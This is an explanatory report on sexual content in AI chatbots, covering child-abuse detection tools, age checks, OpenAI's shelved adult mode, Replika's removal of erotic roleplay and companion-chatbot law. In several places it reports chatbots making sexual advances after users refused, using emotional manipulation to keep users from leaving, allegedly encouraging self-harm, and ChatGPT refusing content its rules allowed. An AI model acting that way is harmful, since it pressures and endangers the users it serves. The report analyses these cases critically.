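The ban restricts serious writers, because a novel about abuse may include a scene it forbids. They can still write about the abuse and its effects without depicting the child sexually, and they don't need a chatbot to write anything beyond that.

OpenAI looks for known abuse images by hash matching, in which software reduces each image to a short code and compares it with the codes of images investigators have already identified. Hash matching can't find new images, so the company also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. OpenAI says it reports all abuse material, and requests for it, to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately bans the accounts involved.

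On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced more tools in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. One is a new image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material and also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. It is free to approved organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

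For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including about 100 abusive ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 10 to 19 percent, and reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photographs. Early users measured different things. At one company, fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualised children.

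The image classifier can't assess a written roleplay, though it could detect a real image that a user uploads as part of one. For text, companies need a different classifier, such as OpenAI's moderation model, which has a category for sexual content involving minors. A character's age may be vague, or the stated age may not fit how the user describes the character, so a classifier that checks only for a number would miss many of these scenes.

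The other new tool is a warning that interrupts people who try to find abuse material in ChatGPT. It explains the possible consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, except to specialist support. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. OpenAI designed the tool with advice from groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

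A 24-hour suspension is surprisingly mild next to OpenAI's stated practice of reporting requests and banning accounts immediately. The two are consistent only if the company reserves suspensions for less clear or less serious attempts. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because someone who has just started looking for abuse material may stop and call a helpline, whereas someone who is banned immediately may go to another service. But a suspension is much too weak a response to someone who uploads abuse images or describes a child they have access to.

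### Objections to checking everyone's age

Age checks affect all users, most of whom are adults. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that the checks would give smaller companies valuable new personal data. These companies have much less money than OpenAI and might be tempted to use the data for advertising. Character.AI's privacy policy already allowed it to share data with advertising partners. On a companion app, the age-check data could link a user's face or passport to their sexual fantasies.

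Age prediction doesn't require an identity document, but many people will find it more disturbing than showing one, because the software analyzes what they talk about and when they are active. It also does this to every user to find the minority who are underage. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, has said that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible".

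The least intrusive arrangement for sexual roleplay would be to keep sexual content off by default and ask for proof of age only when someone turns it on, so most people would never be asked. An outside firm could check the selfie or document, tell the app only that the user is over 18, and delete the image. The app would never learn the user's name, and the firm wouldn't see the chats. The firm would still know which service had requested the check, so a leak could be embarrassing.

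Companies would still need to identify minors under this arrangement, because a chatbot can make an unrequested sexual advance or form a close attachment with a 13-year-old without any sexual content. But an error by the age-prediction software alone couldn't give a child access to an erotic scene.

A 30-year-old whom the software mistakes for a teenager may find it humiliating to send a selfie to prove they are old enough to read a love scene. Other adults may look young, have no passport or fear creating a record of their interests. People whose sexuality could put them in danger at home have particularly good reason to refuse to verify their age.

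Companies can reduce these problems by offering more than one kind of check and letting people appeal wrong results. They can also let an adult misjudged as a minor keep using the chatbot for work, health questions and ordinary fiction, so that the person loses only erotic roleplay until they prove their age. That loss matters, especially for someone who can't safely prove their age, but it is less harmful than letting a companion chatbot make sexual advances to a child.

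## What companies allow adults, and what happened when the rules changed

Companies have made very different choices about what to allow once they know a user is an adult. In October 2026 Meta defended adults' sexual conversations with its Muse agent as lawful behaviour that it had no reason to block. Replika sells a romantic setting, and has allowed explicit roleplay, removed it and then restored it for some users. Character.AI hosts thousands of characters with intimate premises, but its filters cut some of their scenes short. OpenAI's written rules have left room for erotica since February 2025, yet ChatGPT was still restricting it in September 2026.

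### Who can turn sexual content on

Up to three parties influence what a chatbot allows: the provider that trains the model, the developer that builds an app on it, and the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can change within OpenAI's limits.

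If a model's provider permits erotica in suitable contexts, a company making a writing tool for romance novelists can turn it on, while a company using the same model for a homework helper can leave it off. Students can't override the homework company's choice, but a novelist can still ask for a chaste chapter.

This ranking works well for permission but badly for consent. If a developer wrote a persona that flirts persistently, a model that followed only the ranking would keep flirting after the user said "stop". The provider therefore needs a separate rule that the model must always respect a user's refusal, and developers should not be able to switch that rule off. Sexual content should require agreement from all three parties and end when any of them withdraws it.

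### How OpenAI's written rules changed

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024. It said models should not produce content that would be out of place in a professional setting, which "may include erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity". In one of its examples, described by GZERO Media, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct response is a brief refusal.

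In the same document, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Brown, who writes about sex and technology for the magazine Reason, read this as openness to change. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, called the passage shocking in its *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024), coming from a company that had just signed up to principles for preventing child sexual abuse.

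The February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec stopped treating love scenes the same way as slurs. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, only sexual content involving minors was "prohibited". Erotica and gore became "sensitive" content, which a model could produce in appropriate contexts. A model could also translate or otherwise transform sensitive text that a user supplied. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote about intellectual freedom and didn't mention erotica.

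The change didn't make erotica available on request, though many users took it as a promise that it would. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the sentence they seized on: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". But "prohibited" was the name of one category, and erotica outside it still needed an appropriate context. A novel obviously provides one for a sex scene, but it is much less clear that a chatbot playing the user's lover does, although the words might be the same.

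ChatGPT continued to restrict content that users thought the rules allowed. One user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum called *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The poster had asked ChatGPT about the company's plans, and the answer was that explicit content would never be allowed again, which contradicted what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its maker's plans, because the model may be out of date or wrong. The complaint about refusals is more credible. Almost a year later, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult-content option") reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

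The mismatch may arise because the model still refuses as it was trained to under an older rule, because a separate filter blocks what the model would have written, or because the company restricts a product more than its general rules require. Users can't tell which. OpenAI has described the Model Spec as a public framework for how its models should behave, so it would help if the company also published which parts ChatGPT doesn't yet follow.

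### Adult mode, announced and shelved

In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. After criticism, he defended the plan, which became known as adult mode, as a matter of user freedom. Users expected it in December, but Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had said it would launch in early 2026.

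In March 2026 OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode a second time. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI delays adult mode for ChatGPT as core features take priority* (2026), the company wanted to work first on the model's intelligence, personality and ability to help without being asked. Less than three weeks later, on March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) noted that the company had also closed its video app, Sora, that week and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

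One of several reported objections was that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides, and a person in crisis may find it harder to leave, or to doubt, a chatbot they think of as a lover.

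Another objection was that minors could reach adult mode. According to The Decoder, 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI's age prediction still mistook 12 percent of them for adults, about 12 million would have passed the age check. Not all of them would have reached adult mode, but even 1 percent would be 120,000 children.

Investors had recently seen what could go wrong when users of X flooded the site with pictures in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had undressed real people, some of them minors. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026) reports that some regions banned Grok and that xAI had to make changes. The people pictured had not consented, so the case has little bearing on an adult writing a love scene with an invented character. It is more relevant to how quickly a company can lose control of a sexual feature.

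Money and attention probably mattered too. OpenAI was moving towards products for businesses and away from what it called "side quests". A company can drop a marginal product over objections it might have tried to address if the product were central to its business.

OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that the company cited a lack of hard data on how intimate chats affect users and society. Adult mode still had no launch date in early September 2026, and OpenAI has apparently not announced one since. The company also does not seem to have said what findings would change its mind, so the call for more research could delay a decision indefinitely.

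### What happened when Replika removed erotic roleplay

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data-protection authority, the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay for all users without warning. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version. The removal is a natural experiment, since researchers didn't arrange it but can study it by comparing the periods before and after.

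The removal seems to have helped people who had never wanted the advances. Namvarpour and colleagues found that the share of app reviews complaining of harassment fell. But angry subscribers may have been posting reviews about the removal at the same time, which would lower the share even if the number of harassment complaints stayed the same. For example, if 30 of 1,000 reviews complain of harassment and another 1,000 people post reviews demanding refunds, the share halves.

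Other users were distraught. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people had written in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral and searched for mentions of mental health problems and refunds:

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
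|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Some of the increase in negative posts came from people posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, from about 25 to 38 percent. The researchers found no such rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary app update in June 2023, so the season and a general dislike of updates are unlikely explanations.

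The figures on mental health are more alarming but weaker, because 63 posts is a small number and one desperate person can write several. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious mental health effects and found that 34 explicitly described the writer's struggles, nearly always blaming the change in Replika. Of 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 described the companion as completely lost. Users could feel they had lost a companion that still answered every message because it had gone from flirting to refusing overnight.

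The researchers surveyed 120 Replika users to find out whether this was grief or just annoyance at a worse product. The users imagined losing their companion, a pet, a favourite app, a car and other things, and rated their reactions out of 100. They expected losing an app or a car to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product. The average mourning score was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official communities, so the sample probably leaned towards devoted users.

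People also grieve for chatbots that were never sold as lovers. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises the published version of the research, which covers 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and compares Replika's change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. Users talked about loss after both changes, but De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that the reaction was stronger at Replika. This may be because being turned down sexually hurts more than talking to a less friendly assistant. Replika's users may also have already been more attached, since people choose the app for a relationship.

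### Whether a gentler change would have hurt less

Companies sometimes have to remove a feature, so it helps to know which parts of the process cause harm. Do, Yuan and colleagues (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026) compiled a list of 30 occasions when a company altered or ended people's relationships with chatbots. They had enough data to study 19 of them, using more than seven million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They also tracked unrelated communities, such as one about films, to account for changes in mood across Reddit.

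On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent after a change, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent. These are relative increases, so if 2 percent of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2 percent would afterwards. The estimate is uncertain, and its 95 percent range includes a small decrease.

Changes that took away something people relied on for the relationship, as Replika's did, were worse than changes that made the chatbot less convenient or less pleasant. Other things being equal, if a milder change left the odds of suicidal language unchanged, one like Replika's would raise them by about 46 percent. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using the old version. Replika gave no notice, and the researchers recorded no such help at the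 time. They don't give a separate estimate for Replika. They also mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, so their averages are probably too high for updates in general.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues tested the remedy that Replika eventually chose. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, while others read that nothing about it had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version:

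| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The numbers are average mourning scores out of 100. Offering a way back reduced mourning over a cold companion by about a quarter, but people still mourned much more than if nothing had changed. When the companion hadn't changed, the offer made people slightly sadder, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Participants were reacting to a few sentences, and most thought of their companion as a friend, so the results might differ for erotic roleplay.

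Replika's cutoff date could support a better study. Only users who had joined before February 1 could get erotic roleplay back, and people who joined just before that date were probably much like those who joined just after. The company could compare how often each group flagged messages as offensive, cancelled subscriptions or wrote about distress in the following months. If the earlier group flagged no more messages than the later one, that would suggest the company can offer erotic roleplay to people who choose it without bringing back the harassment.

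### What is known about adults who want it

The reactions to the removal are easy to misuse, because supporters of erotic chatbots can cite them as proof that the feature was valuable, and opponents as proof that people were dependent on it. Both may be right. People grieve when a dog dies or a marriage ends, but grief alone doesn't show that they should have avoided either. A study of the feature's removal can't show whether users were better or worse off while they had it, which is the question that matters.

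Research on companion chatbots in general is mixed. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than texting with a randomly chosen person. Do and colleagues cite a longer experiment in which heavier users of chatbots were lonelier and more dependent, though lonelier people may also use chatbots more. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined Reddit data with interviews. Companions gave users comfort and a place to rehearse conversations, but signs of distress in their posts increased. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says we don't yet know how these systems affect us.

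None of this work separates the effects of erotic roleplay from those of the rest of the interaction. A person who spends an evening on an explicit scene may also be listened to, flattered and kept from sleeping, any of which could affect their mood. The evidence on wanted erotic roleplay itself comes mostly from users' own accounts. Some value the privacy, and a smaller number describe compulsive use.

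A company could study the effects of erotic roleplay by using a waiting list. It would invite adults who had already asked for the feature and verified their age, give half of them access at once and the other half after three months, and keep the chatbot otherwise the same. Researchers could then compare the groups' loneliness, sleep, time in the app and relationships with other people. Nobody would receive sexual content they hadn't requested, and the second group would lose only three months of access. The study would answer much of what OpenAI said it wanted to know, but it wouldn't show the effects after several years.

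### The case for allowing it

The main argument for allowing sexual roleplay is that adults are entitled to make their own choices about sex, including ones others find sad or distasteful. An adult can buy an erotic novel without explaining why, and a scene with an invented adult character wrongs nobody on most views. Critics answer that a chatbot, unlike a novel, may pressure people to stay. De Freitas describes an audit of five large companion platforms, which all used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye. One character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them leaving. These tactics kept people talking longer.

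That answer is a good reason to ban the tactics, which would be just as wrong in a chatbot that only offered friendship. A company could ban them and still allow erotic scenes. The answer also limits what the argument from choice can justify, since a user who stays because the app made them feel guilty is hardly choosing freely.

A second argument concerns expression. Some people use these scenes to explore desires they can't safely discuss with anyone, and others are writers whose work includes sex. *Technically Love* identified 169 posts, about 5 percent of its collection, that complained about companion apps' filters and policies. One user complained that their chatbot had been replaced by a "PG-13 Replika". Any single company can fairly say that it has no duty to write erotica, just as a publisher can decline a manuscript, but this is less convincing if a few companies supply most of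 the capable models and they all refuse.

The practical argument for allowing erotic roleplay is that people who can't get it from a careful company will get it from a careless one. Some support comes from a study, cited by Do and colleagues, of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. Many of them tried to recreate their companion on another platform. But allowing erotic roleplay also attracts people who weren't looking for it elsewhere. Suppose it drew 300,000 people away from badly run apps, and two million others tried it for the first time because it was now easy to get. That would be an improvement only if the first group gained more in safety than the second group lost, and nobody has measured either.

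### The case for prohibiting it

Opponents worry most about dependence. Sex can strengthen an attachment, and the company then controls something the user finds very hard to give up. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that this worry was one source of the pushback at OpenAI. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that banning sexual content wouldn't solve the problem, because people became attached to a general-purpose chatbot that restricted erotica. If dependence is the danger, limits on manipulation, notice before changes and some way to keep an old version would protect more people than such a ban. Still, Replika users reacted more strongly, which is consistent with sex making the attachment worse.

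The risk of minors gaining access is a better argument for delaying sexual content for adults than for banning it permanently. That risk depends on how well a particular company checks ages, which can improve. Still, supporters of allowing the content should admit that some children will get past even a strict check, as some do with every product restricted to adults.

The hardest objection to allowing sexual content is that companies can't reliably tell a wanted scene from an abusive one. A company can enforce a ban on all sexual content fairly easily, but if it allows some, its software has to detect when a willing user no longer consents. Supporters can reply that settings and safewords reduce the guesswork, but the chatbot will still sometimes send something unwanted during a chosen scene before the user can press stop.

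So a ban takes something away from willing adults to protect others from unwanted sexual messages. The value of that protection depends on the product. In 2022, Replika users who had chosen a "brother" still received advances, so removing the feature was defensible, though doing it overnight was not. An app that kept sexual content off by default and stopped at the first "no" would have a much weaker reason to refuse adults who asked for it.

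## What the law requires and who is liable

Sexual harassment law in the United States mainly covers work and education. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make an employer liable when someone harasses its staff, and Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 applies to schools and universities that receive federal money. These laws don't protect a customer whose companion app keeps making advances, because the customer is not the company's employee or student.

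A few harassment laws apply to people who sell goods or services. Section 51.9 of California's Civil Code covers severe or pervasive sexual harassment in business, service and professional relationships, such as those with a doctor or landlord. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids service providers to harass the people they serve. Its definition of harassment includes unwanted sexual conduct that violates someone's dignity, even unintentionally. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act also covers harassment by providers of goods and services.

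These laws fit a Replika user's complaint well, but their drafters had human harassers in mind. Apparently no court has decided whether a chatbot's advance counts as the company's own conduct. A British case, *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), suggests that it could. A former customer sued under the Protection from Harassment Act after receiving months of automated bills and threats over money she didn't owe. The company argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had produced them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument and let the case go ahead. The Act requires a course of conduct, so one unwanted advance wouldn't be enough.

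Most legal action against chatbot companies has relied on consumer protection, product liability and data protection law, and on new statutes about companion chatbots.

### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video-game characters that can't discuss sex or other subjects unrelated to the game. A general-purpose chatbot could be covered if it can sustain a relationship.

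When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from generating images or other visual material that shows sexually explicit conduct, and from telling the minor outright to take part in it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from federal law on child exploitation and includes intercourse and sexual abuse.

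The wording leaves a large gap. If a service knows that a user is 15 and its innkeeper describes undressing the traveller, the scene contains no visual material. The company may not have broken this rule unless the text also tells the teenager to do something sexual. Lawmakers have considered closing the gap with a later bill, described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, that would cover explicit "material" without limiting it to images.

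Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the three states' laws. Washington's covers "suggestive dialogue" with minors as well as explicit content. Oregon's forbids a companion chatbot to simulate romantic interest or use sexual innuendo with a user the company has reason to believe is a minor. In California and Oregon, injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington relies on its general consumer protection law, which normally lets people sue only for injury to their business or property. A teenager there might therefore be able to sue over money wasted on a subscription but not over panic attacks.

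New York has two laws on chatbots. The first, in effect since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services, the ABA Journal reports. It has no rule on sexual content. The second, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans 12 kinds of chatbot features for minors, including sexually explicit output, flattery and any suggestion of a personal relationship.

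The newer law also applies to any user whose age the company hasn't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). An adult who hasn't proved their age should therefore receive no sexual content, wanted or unwanted. Once they do, the law no longer protects them from unwanted advances.

One of the 12 bans prohibits a chatbot from using "matters personal to the user" that it learned in an earlier session. Read literally, the ban might prevent the chatbot from acting on a minor's earlier request to stop flirting. The chatbot shouldn't flirt with a minor in any case, but it would help if the attorney general's rules said that a company may store a user's refusal.

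The main American laws and the leading federal bill compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Duty concerning sexual content | Who it protects | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Prevent explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Known minors | Injured users can sue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's first companion law | None | Nobody, as to sexual content | Attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
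| New York S9051B | No explicit output | Minors and users of unchecked age | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Signed; due to start January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Prevent explicit content and suggestive dialogue | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Attorney general and consumers | Due to start January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No simulated romance or innuendo; prevent explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct | Known or suspected minors | Injured users can sue | Due to start January 2027 |
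| New Hampshire HB 143 | No encouraging or soliciting of sexual conduct | Children | Child-endangerment law | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal GUARD Act | No sexually explicit conduct with minors; no AI companions for minors at all | Minors | Criminal penalties for companies | Passed by a Senate committee in April 2026 |

None of these measures treats an unwanted sexual message to an adult as a separate wrong. The start date of New York's second law is slightly uncertain. The bill's text and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* both give January 1, but Bot Mutiny also found a news report that gave June 1.

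According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 states had chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Nebraska's law takes effect in July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most such laws restrict sexual content for minors, and that some states apply their restrictions to everyone to avoid checking ages. Applying them to everyone spares adults some unwanted messages but also restricts what willing adults can receive.

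In September 2026, California enacted another law, which limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) adds that developers must publish annual child-safety assessments and submit their products to independent audits. An auditor could pose as a 14-year-old and check whether a chatbot flirts, which is far more useful than waiting for a child to sue.

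The GUARD Act would go furthest by banning AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad. The House passed a separate child-safety package in June, and another Senate committee later advanced four proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

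Legislators probably focused on minors because a child's age is a clearer legal test than an adult's consent. A law about unwanted content would have to define refusal and specify how long it lasts. That is difficult when a user types "no" in character, but much easier when the user has saved a setting or used a safeword.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use strict age checks to keep children away from it. These rules exempt text-only pornography, so, like California's law, they largely don't cover written roleplay. The act's other duties mainly apply to search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content, which leaves out some private chatbots. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbots follow the act's rules on illegal content. Most unwanted sexual messages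 to adults aren't illegal content, so that change would do little to stop them. Sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals is also a crime in Britain, but the offence depends on the sender having a certain purpose, which software doesn't have.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI. It also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it has no rule specifically on sexual chat. Older consumer law may be more useful to adults. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits selling through harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. A chatbot's sexual advance that ends in a subscription offer could fall under that ban if it would lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

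In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion services to keep sexually explicit conversations away from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, had already sent legal notices to Character.AI and three other companion companies, asking how they protect children. The codes do not require services to keep these conversations away from adults who refuse them.

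### What regulators have found about Replika and are asking others

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order temporarily barring Luka, the maker of Replika, from processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The app didn't check ages, and the authority pointed to replies that were inappropriate for minors. It also objected that Luka seemed to rely on a contract to justify using children's data, though children can't enter into such a contract. Luka later removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, although the order concerned data.

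The 2023 order rested on preliminary concerns, but in 2025, after a full investigation, the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no age checks at the time of that order despite saying it excluded minors. It also found flaws in the age checks Luka introduced later. These findings concern privacy and age, and the authority did not rule that Replika had sexually harassed adults.

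Data protection law could apply more directly to unwanted advances to adults. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information about someone's sex life gets extra protection, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it. If a companion chatbot made an advance based on what a person had confided about their desires, the person could argue that they never consented to that use. This claim depends on the use of personal data, so it wouldn't help someone who received a scripted advance.

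In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders didn't accuse them of breaking the law. Luka, which makes Replika, did not receive an order, although campaigners had filed a complaint with the FTC about Replika's marketing that January.

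The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include selling a "friend" setting that doesn't stop sexual advances. When the users are adults, this is probably the simplest case to make, because it depends on what the company promised and what the product did. Nobody has to prove a psychological injury or decide whether software can harass. However, individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, so they have to rely on the agency or on state law.

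### The cases against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Character Technologies' chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. Another suit, filed in Texas that December, alleged that a girl had received sexualised messages on the company's service from the age of nine.

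In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not decide whether Character.AI harmed the boy.

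Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families before any trial. The terms are sealed, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). A settlement gives families money and certainty, but no court decides whether the product was defective or caused a death.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, and in October released previously redacted parts of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and suggested starving for a week or two. In another, it allegedly suggested new places for a user to cut themselves. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, although it alleges that some were children.

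The newly released examples in that account involve no sexual messages, but they are relevant because they describe a chatbot making a dangerous conversation worse, much as Replika's did with unwanted advances. They remain allegations, and Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour but couldn't. However, Character.AI had added safeguards since 2025, so that test is weak evidence of how the service behaved then.

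### Selling people's intimate conversations

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which meant a buyer might acquire its users' conversations. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case with that of 23andMe, the genetic-testing company that went bankrupt while holding its customers' DNA data. Chat histories can be just as revealing, since they may include a sexual orientation the user has told nobody else about or an assault they described to a character.

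Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of the chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A buyer won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and adults' data will transfer with it, but under-18s' accounts and data will not.

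Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale of user data would break a promise in the company's privacy policy, the court generally has to consider the sale's effect on privacy, with advice from an independent ombudsman. But many policies say that data may pass to a new owner, and users accept them without reading them. Under affirmative consent, agreeing to an erotic scene with a company's character wouldn't count as agreeing to let a future owner read it or train a model on it.

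One argument for transferring the data is that the companion would otherwise lose its memory of the user. People who grieved when Replika changed overnight might be just as upset by that loss. The buyer could ask each user whether to transfer, download or delete their history, and delete it if they don't answer. That would protect people who left years ago, but some current users would lose a companion because they missed an email.

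Excluding minors requires knowing who they are. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would have their conversations transferred with everyone else's, including any sexual messages the chatbot sent them. The buyer might also acquire evidence of past harassment without liability for it, because buyers in this kind of sale usually take a company's assets free of earlier claims. The people who brought those claims would have to seek payment from whatever the old company has left.

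### Liability for one unwanted advance

In the invented exchange about dinner, the chatbot apologised when the user told it to stop, then made another advance. Suppose the user is an adult who had chosen the "friend" setting and sues the company in the United States over that last message.

A user who sues would probably start by arguing that the app's design is defective. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. The user could point to a program that blocks sexual content after a refusal until the user turns it back on. The company might reply that "stop" is often part of a story, but that argument is weak if the user had asked for a friend and hadn't started a roleplay. The company might also argue that software is a service, so product liability doesn't apply. Judge Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed as far as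 they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it, though her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The user could also argue that the company failed to warn them that "friend" companions make sexual advances. They would have to show that a warning would have changed what they did, which is plausible for someone who wanted only a friend. If the company did warn them, this claim would be much weaker. The design claim could still survive, because a notice that a chatbot may ignore refusals doesn't excuse a company that could easily have made it respect them.

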